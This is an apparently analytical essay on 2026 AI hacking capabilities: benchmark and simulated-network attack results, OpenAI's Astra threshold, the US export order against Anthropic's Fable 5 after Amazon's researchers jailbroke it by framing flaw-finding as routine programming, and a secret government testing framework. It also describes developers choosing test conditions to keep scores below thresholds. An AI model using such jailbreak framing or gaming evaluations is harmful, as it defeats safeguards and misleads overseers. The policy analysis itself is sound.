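AISLE's results concern finding flaws. The evidence for a large advance is stronger for the next step, turning flaws into working attacks. Cheng and colleagues reported results on ExploitBench, a university-led test using 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' programs. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in 21 cases, and the next best model did so in two. Anthropic ran the test on its own models, but the test's designers checked the results and transcripts. On Epoch AI's index of hacking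 tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

If AISLE is right about finding flaws, hacking in general is a larger danger than people had thought, and restricting this one model does less to prevent it. Opponents of encryption controls argued similarly when they pointed to foreign products. The results on exploits are a better reason for the restriction, but only a temporary one, since Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

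### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview directly, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's reports. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

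In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete this attack.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. By a standard statistical method, 3 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60 per cent, and 6 out of 10 with a rate of about 31 to 83 per cent. These ranges overlap, so chance could explain the apparent improvement on the first attack. The newer version's success on the second attack is further evidence that it was better. Even a few successes show that an attack is possible, and an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate.

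These results confirm that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody had given it access. They don't show whether it could defeat good defences, because the simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute was testing what the model could do, not what it had already found, so it did not check the thousands of flaws. Its results made Anthropic's general warning more credible but did not reduce the uncertainty about the unpublished reports.

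### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, without giving test scores, that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this view the previous night, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI told Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules.

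A developer's statement that it cannot rule out a danger reveals little about the size of that danger. One company might make it whenever it sees a 5 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and another only at 50 per cent. OpenAI did not say what probability it uses. Such a statement is also hard to disprove later. Even if Astra had turned out to be well below the threshold, it would still have been true that OpenAI could not rule the danger out in August. Listeners therefore cannot compile a record of false alarms from such statements. OpenAI's pause was more informative than its statement because it delayed the company's own work.

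The statement was still a reasonable basis for a precaution. OpenAI would have taken a greater risk by carrying on as usual until it was certain, and stricter security during a few weeks of tests is a small burden compared with a serious attack. The statement would be a weaker reason for a long or expensive restriction.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that its model Astra meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently published flaws in the part of Chrome that ExploitBench covers. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In another test it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

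Outsiders can check a finding like this more easily. The browser's developers will know whether the two new flaws are real, and other researchers can test the released model. But OpenAI named neither the browser nor the operating system in its expert-led tests. Its published examples involve only browsers and an operating system, while its threshold requires success against "many" critical systems or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had evidence about more systems or judged that these were enough.

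### Commercial reasons to warn or stay silent

A warning about a model can also advertise it, since a model that can break into any major operating system must also be good at writing software. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after its warning, and that two months later anyone could pay to use the technology with some guardrails added. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, then released the next version on 9 June. It may have made rapid progress on safeguards in those 18 days, or customer demand may have made it more willing to accept the safeguards it already had.

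The restriction also cost Anthropic money, because for two months it could not sell its best model to most customers, and it gave away credits. This makes its warning more credible, unless the publicity was worth more than the lost sales. Outsiders cannot calculate whether it was, but they can give more weight to the statements of the British institute, which had no product to sell, than to Anthropic's own.

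A developer can also profit from staying silent about a dangerous capability, because under a policy like OpenAI's, finding one obliges it to delay a launch, pay for safeguards or limit access. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. A developer that wanted to avoid this could test with a small token budget, test an early version, or interpret "many hardened systems" strictly. It could also accept weak safeguards as sufficient. In the document that announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. This second conclusion deserves closer checking than the first, which made the launch harder, because it allowed the launch to go ahead. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden hacking help, up from 59 per cent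 for its previous model. It did not explain in that document why the remaining 8.5 per cent was acceptable.

Critics are more likely to notice exaggeration than understatement. People like Garrity can compare a dramatic claim with the public catalogue, but they have nothing specific to check when a model launches without a warning. The known cases of suspected exaggeration therefore cannot show which fault is more common. Outsiders could detect understatement more easily if developers had to announce their tests in advance and publish a result for each, because they would notice when a result was missing. Some disclosure laws are meant to achieve part of this.

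## The 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement that its safeguards were good enough, and the company had to switch off its two newest models. The Commerce Department published neither the order nor the evidence for it. Anthropic publicly described both, but it was losing sales and had an interest in making the evidence look weak. Much of the government's account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

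### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which cites a source close to the company.

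Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had declared the company a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a further dispute over who could use Mythos Preview. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. This history gave officials reasons to act that had nothing to do with Fable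 5's safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the later concern about the model was a pretext.

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify security flaws by presenting the task as ordinary programming work. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials and then with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned it during a call about something else. According to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

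An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 pm on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spoke to senior officials in three calls. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 pm neither model was available to anyone.

### What the letter did in law

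Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that it does not publish them. People learned of this one because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or give any foreign national access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story.

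Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it demand a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-control power before.

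The order depended on a new interpretation of "export". Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and do not receive copies. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, although the law limits judicial review of export orders.

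A rule about foreigners stopped Americans from using the models because export law also covers foreigners inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A Canadian engineer using Fable 5 in Seattle would therefore have needed a licence, as would many of Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking only the person who opened an account would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that a foreign employee could use a model indirectly, through a company tool that passes requests to it. With several weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps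 have kept the models available to organisations that vouched for their staff.

### Who had seen the evidence

Reporters who read the letter described it differently. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters wrote in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026) that he acted because officials feared foreign military intelligence might use the models. Both can be right, since Lutnick named the kind of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to show that it existed. Anthropic likewise complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had read a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

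| People involved | Evidence they had seen by 18 June |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | Their own tests, which they wrote up in a report |
| US officials | Amazon's report, and possibly intelligence |
| Anthropic | A report it took to be the basis of the order, and what officials told it by phone |
| Katie Moussouris, a security expert | The report, which Anthropic gave her |
| The other experts who signed an open letter | Public accounts, but not the report |
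| Four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick | By their own account, public reports and talks with experts |

The only evidence outsiders know much about was therefore a private company's research, which Anthropic was able to show to someone else. Encryption exporters had been worse off when officials refused them licences on classified grounds. But officials may have had more than Amazon's report. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials worried about access from China, where somebody might also copy the model by studying its answers. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press coverage, Semafor's unnamed sources added that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion was unclear.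 If the suspicion was correct, it would explain the government's hurry much better than Amazon's report does, and intelligence agencies would have had good reason to keep the details secret.

Moussouris, who runs a security company and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the paper should never have led to an export control. She thought the researchers had asked the model for things that people defending software need every day, and that blocking such requests would make the model worse at defence. Her account is more useful than Anthropic's because she had no product to sell in this market and Amazon could have contradicted her. But Anthropic chose her, and it was free to pick someone it expected to agree.

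In any case, officials did not accept her as a neutral reviewer. According to Kahn (2026) in Fortune, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". It had not helped that Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had dismissed as head of the government's cybersecurity agency, vouched for her analysis.

Anthropic's description of the evidence changed. On 12 June it described a small number of minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June it disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that all eight other models it tested produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that was not already available. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and outsiders could not repeat it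 without Amazon's report.

### The government's reasons

The case for the order required officials to believe both that the underlying model was unusually dangerous and that Fable 5's safeguards might not stop the public from using that model's abilities.

Anthropic itself had argued for the first step since April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none had passed the bar Mythos set. The official said models at that level would have to go through the administration so it could first make sure the government's own defences were ready.

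On the second step, officials did not need to prove that Amazon had unlocked the model's full abilities. Amazon had found a way past one safeguard within about two days of launch, and a foreign intelligence service might search for longer and keep its findings secret. Anthropic replied that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

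Amazon's warning deserved more weight than a rival's would have, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. But Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, and that broader concern was no reason to restrict Anthropic alone.

The two sides could also have disagreed in good faith about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, later proposed scoring each jailbreak on four measures: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 rests mostly on the first two. Its argument that the technique was simple and easy to reproduce on other models would not have reassured an official who cared most about how easy the jailbreak was to find.

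### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, the investor who had compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, gave the administration's version on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had declined, and that the administration had then imposed the order "reluctantly". IAPP quotes a senior White House official telling Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had at first denied there was a real issue, while a source close to the company said that it had not refused to resolve the problem.

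These accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that it had not done so before the letter arrived. Cai and Haslett report that Amodei thought there had been a misunderstanding and argued that such a specific bypass was much less dangerous than a universal one. The accounts disagree about whether he was willing to fix the bypass. His willingness probably made little practical difference, because Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard within the 90-minute deadline.

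Anthropic could, however, have suspended Fable 5 for a few days while its engineers and the government's examined the report. A source who described the government's thinking to Axios said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have avoided the order. A pause would have been a fairly small concession from a company that had told the public how dangerous this kind of model could be. Amodei's reluctance is also understandable, since the government had not put its evidence in writing and was asking him to recall a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

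### Senator Warner's statement

On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner argued at a hearing for mandatory tests of advanced models before release. Warner, a Democrat and the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos needed only hours, rather than weeks, to get into "almost all of our classified systems".

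Some people on social media took this to mean that an AI model had attacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal test, in which the agency reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that the remark should not be read literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Warner also did not say in that remark whether the testers had given the model initial access to the networks, as the AI Security Institute did in its simulated attacks.

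The NSA had not publicly confirmed any of this when these reports appeared. Straight Arrow writes that the agency had not said what it found, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that no government agency had confirmed the claim. In an account of the order itself, an anonymous White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". This account of the NSA's opinion was also secondhand, and the official did not say what the agency had checked.

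Warner's statement is still evidence. He named his source, who could have corrected him, and he depends on the NSA's trust for his committee work. He wanted mandatory testing, which gave him a reason to choose a dramatic example, but he was not trying to justify the export order. His account makes the first step of the government's case more believable. It has little bearing on the second, because a test of Mythos on classified networks cannot show how much of that ability Amazon's researchers had reached through Fable 5.

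Warner himself considered the order illegitimate, though he found the general threat credible. He told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that some export restrictions on AI models might be warranted, but that the government should base them on a transparent process with consistent standards. He said the administration's hostility towards Anthropic raised serious questions about whether it was acting on "objective national security concerns or something else". In the terms of the earlier worked example, Warner thought this administration might well have issued such an order even if the danger was small, so for him the order was weak evidence of a serious danger.

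The order also took Mythos away from people who were using it for defence. Defense One (2026), citing a post that drew on an official, reported that the NSA's red team lost access because its permission to use the model came through Project Glasswing. The AI Security Institute and other users in allied countries also lost access.

### Objections from experts and Congress

On Sunday 14 June more than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. By the next day it had about 100 signatures, including those of people at Nvidia, Google and Adobe.

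The signatories wrote that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They argued that other models, including a Chinese one that US controls did not cover, could do the kind of code review that Amazon had tested. Like the opponents of encryption controls, they could argue this without having seen the secret evidence.

The signatories went further than Anthropic. In its 30 June statement, the company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. It agreed with the signatories only that the reported jailbreak did not give access to those abilities. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. They knew from daily work what other models could do, so they were qualified to judge the published description of the jailbreak, but they could not rule out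 that officials knew of a worse one.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), has 12 questions. The members asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk, the technical tests behind the decision and the names of the bodies that had contributed to them. They asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability and whether the department had tested those models by the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen before officials lifted the order.

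The representatives asked Lutnick to reply by 26 June and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary. Several of their questions did not require him to disclose intelligence. He could have said when officials first contacted Anthropic, or who had the power to restore access, without helping an attacker or exposing a source.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington on the weekend after the order, and the company and the government talked almost every day. By Tuesday 16 June they had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts at the time said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. Two days later, Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal that included a shared way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is. Fortune (2026) reported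 that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick, while Amodei kept out of the way to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to trusted partners listed in an annex to his letter. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It did not cover Fable 5. He wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*) and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate on that promise. He kept the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

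The order's legal basis helps explain why the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That basis was the risk that a foreign military-intelligence service would obtain a model, which depends on who uses the model as well as what it can do. The department could assess a short list of American organisations much more easily than the whole public.

Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, having trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. It seems that the behaviour could be blocked after all, but with a drawback,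 as she had expected.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

Anthropic also undertook to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick gave Anthropic's commitments, including a promise to detect and address security risks proactively, as the reason for lifting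 the restrictions.

Lutnick's public explanation was brief. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a statement in which he referred to his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. "Now" implies that the risks had fallen since 12 June, but the statement does not describe them at either date. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes another post, in which he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

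### Why the order lasted 18 days

The new classifier is the most obvious reason Fable 5 returned when it did. Sacks had said on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and officials told the company much the same during the talks. But a fix for one technique was far less than the unbreakable safeguards that officials had reportedly demanded, so either the reports exaggerated the demand or the government settled for less. The classifier also does not explain why Mythos 5 came back four days earlier, because the government dealt with the problem for that model by limiting who could use it.

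Anthropic's commitments probably mattered too, because Lutnick cited them in both of his later letters. The government would have wanted them whatever Amazon had found. The executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation on testing, and Anthropic had a strong reason to cooperate after losing its best products for over two weeks. Other developers could also see a reason to cooperate. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request and without any order. One person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the action against Anthropic amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

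The order's breadth harmed both sides. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of $965 billion, and investors now knew that the government might remove its main products in an afternoon. The government had cut off its own testers, American operators of critical infrastructure and its allies. When officials partially restored access, they first gave Mythos 5 back to organisations that defend American infrastructure, which suggests that this harm influenced them. An order that covered only named countries, or only Fable 5, would have created fewer opponents and might have lasted longer. The department also faced a lawsuit over a legal theory that its own earlier opinions seemed to contradict, and it may have preferred not to defend the order in court.

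It is harder to show that the missing evidence affected when the order ended. Lutnick withdrew the order without publishing any evidence, and press accounts of the talks describe arguments about safeguards and trust, not disclosure. The order ended much sooner than the encryption controls, which also rested on secret evidence, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. But secrecy did lose the government potential allies. Warner believed that Mythos was dangerous and favoured stricter rules for AI, and Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but both objected to how the administration had acted.

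The secrecy also limits what other developers can learn from the case. The government acted over a jailbreak that Anthropic, Moussouris and many other specialists considered minor, but developers do not know whether officials had evidence of a more serious problem, judged the same evidence more strictly or distrusted Anthropic. They therefore cannot tell which of their own models might face a similar order.

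## Secret criteria in the US testing programme for AI models

Ten days before the export order against Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an order setting up a standing programme for testing AI models. Officials have kept both the programme's rules and its tests secret, so it has not shown developers what kind of model the government would object to.

### Why an examination needs secret questions but not secret rules

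Medical licensing examiners keep the questions secret because candidates who knew them could memorise the answers, and the score would no longer measure medical knowledge. This reason does not apply to the syllabus, the pass mark, or the rules on who must take the examination and who marks it. Candidates who know the pass mark still have to learn medicine to reach it. If these rules were secret too, a rejected candidate could not tell whether she had done badly or the examiners disliked her. Hiding the list of candidates as well would prevent patients from finding out whether their doctor had ever taken the examination.

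Keeping the questions secret matters even more in a test of hacking ability. A developer could train its model on published tasks, and the tasks might also reveal unrepaired flaws or an intelligence agency's techniques. Publishing the procedure creates none of these dangers, and neither does disclosing, once a model is on sale, that the government tested it.

It is harder to decide whether the threshold should be secret, because a developer that hopes to avoid government review wants its model to look weak, whereas medical candidates want a high score. If the developer knew the threshold, it could choose test conditions that kept the model's score just below it. This is a good reason to hide the number in a compulsory scheme, but a weaker one in a voluntary scheme, where the developer can avoid review by not submitting the model. Officials could also describe in words what the threshold measures,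 as OpenAI does for its own "Critical" level, without publishing a score.

### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. The order itself is public and appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

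A participating developer first asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, and the public may wait longer than those partners.

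The order classifies only the testing process, and it allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers. It does not define a covered model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress. The threshold determines which models the government examines, but the order does not state what a model must do to pass or what happens if it fails.

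### The halt to public reports by CAISI

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the main government body testing models before release, and it published some of its findings. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from the week after the signing, reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

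The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was cooperating closely, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Some of the Journal's sources saw the instruction as part of a struggle over who would control testing, in which OpenAI and other companies wanted to preserve CAISI's role. If the sources are right, the halt may explain why Anthropic, and not CAISI, told the public what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

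The center's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service. But its published assessments gave outsiders a model comparison from an organization with no product to sell. The public lost that comparison at about the time the government's decisions began to affect which models people could use.

### The framework completed in August

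On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The official did not claim that it was classified. According to Axios, as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official said that the fact that documents were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

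The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review the text. 高 (2026) described the meeting in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The White House confirmed that it would give the details only to companies that attended. Attendees said that the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final.

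Critics included supporters of both parties. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House which standards it used to assess models and called for public rules. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made the same request in a letter to the White House. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that people had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. The government could explain its legal powers without revealing anything about hacking.

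### The freedom-of-information case

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis. It also requested similar information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. It sued four agencies on 1 September. In its complaint, the group expressly excluded the classified tests and thresholds from what it was seeking.

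The group wanted the documents quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the rules were applied again with each release, and that nobody could examine them in time to make a difference. One of the agencies, the Office of the National Cyber Director, had replied only that limited resources would delay its answer.

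The White House science office then released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely blacked out. They showed little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had been part of the discussions.

The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which describes each withheld document without revealing it.

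| Withheld documents | Pages | Main reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for covered models, 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal advice |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, 24 May | 7 | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

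The government's position on the framework apparently changed. In August an official implied that it was unclassified, but in October the government relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. Somebody may have classified the text in the meantime, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The government also claimed that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is hard to believe that a seven-page framework contains no harmless sentence when the order behind it is public.

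The government's reason for hiding the partners' names is more convincing. It wrote that the names came from confidential customer lists, and a published list would also show foreign spies which organisations to break into if they wanted an unreleased model. This does not justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners, because an excluded hospital or software company could use the criteria to judge whether it qualified without learning who had been accepted.

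In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article of 13 October, lists questions that were still unanswered, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments, some of which run their own tests.

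### The argument for secrecy

The best defence of the secrecy comes from a Semafor columnist, who argued that the programme's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for both attack and defence. A government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. On this view, the programme was never meant to certify models as safe. The order's text partly supports this, because it describes early access as a way to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure and includes no promise of a public verdict on the models.

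The columnist also thought critics were wrong to assume that the secrecy concealed a well-developed system, since "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and scientific progress to make safe. Officials who are still learning how to test models will probably change their methods often. If they published an early version of those methods, companies might design products around it, and the public might mistake a rough check for a guarantee.

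But a document's immaturity is a better reason to mark it as provisional than to hide it, because outside specialists could help improve a weak draft. The same columnist conceded that secrecy about the whole process does not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The programme has also gone beyond giving the government a head start. Officials have helped decide which companies and customers get a model first, which gives those they choose a valuable advantage.

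### The argument against secret criteria

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made the critics' case in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He accepted that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but argued that specific restrictions could protect those details. He saw no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. If a model passes, people may suspect that its developer has friends in government or that the testers ignored a flaw. If officials stop a model, as they did with Anthropic's, people may suspect that they are biased against its developer.

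Suspicion can greatly weaken a pass as evidence of safety, even when officials are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that officials pass 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. A pass is then nearly five times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, which makes it useful evidence. Now suppose the public believes that officials pass half of a favoured company's models whatever the tests show. To the public, a pass for that company is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (97.5 per cent against 60).

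Refusals lose even more of their value as evidence. In this example, honest officials stop 80 per cent of unsafe models and 5 per cent of safe ones, so an unsafe model is 16 times as likely to be stopped as a safe one. If people think that officials stop half of a disliked company's models regardless of the tests, that ratio falls to about 1.7.

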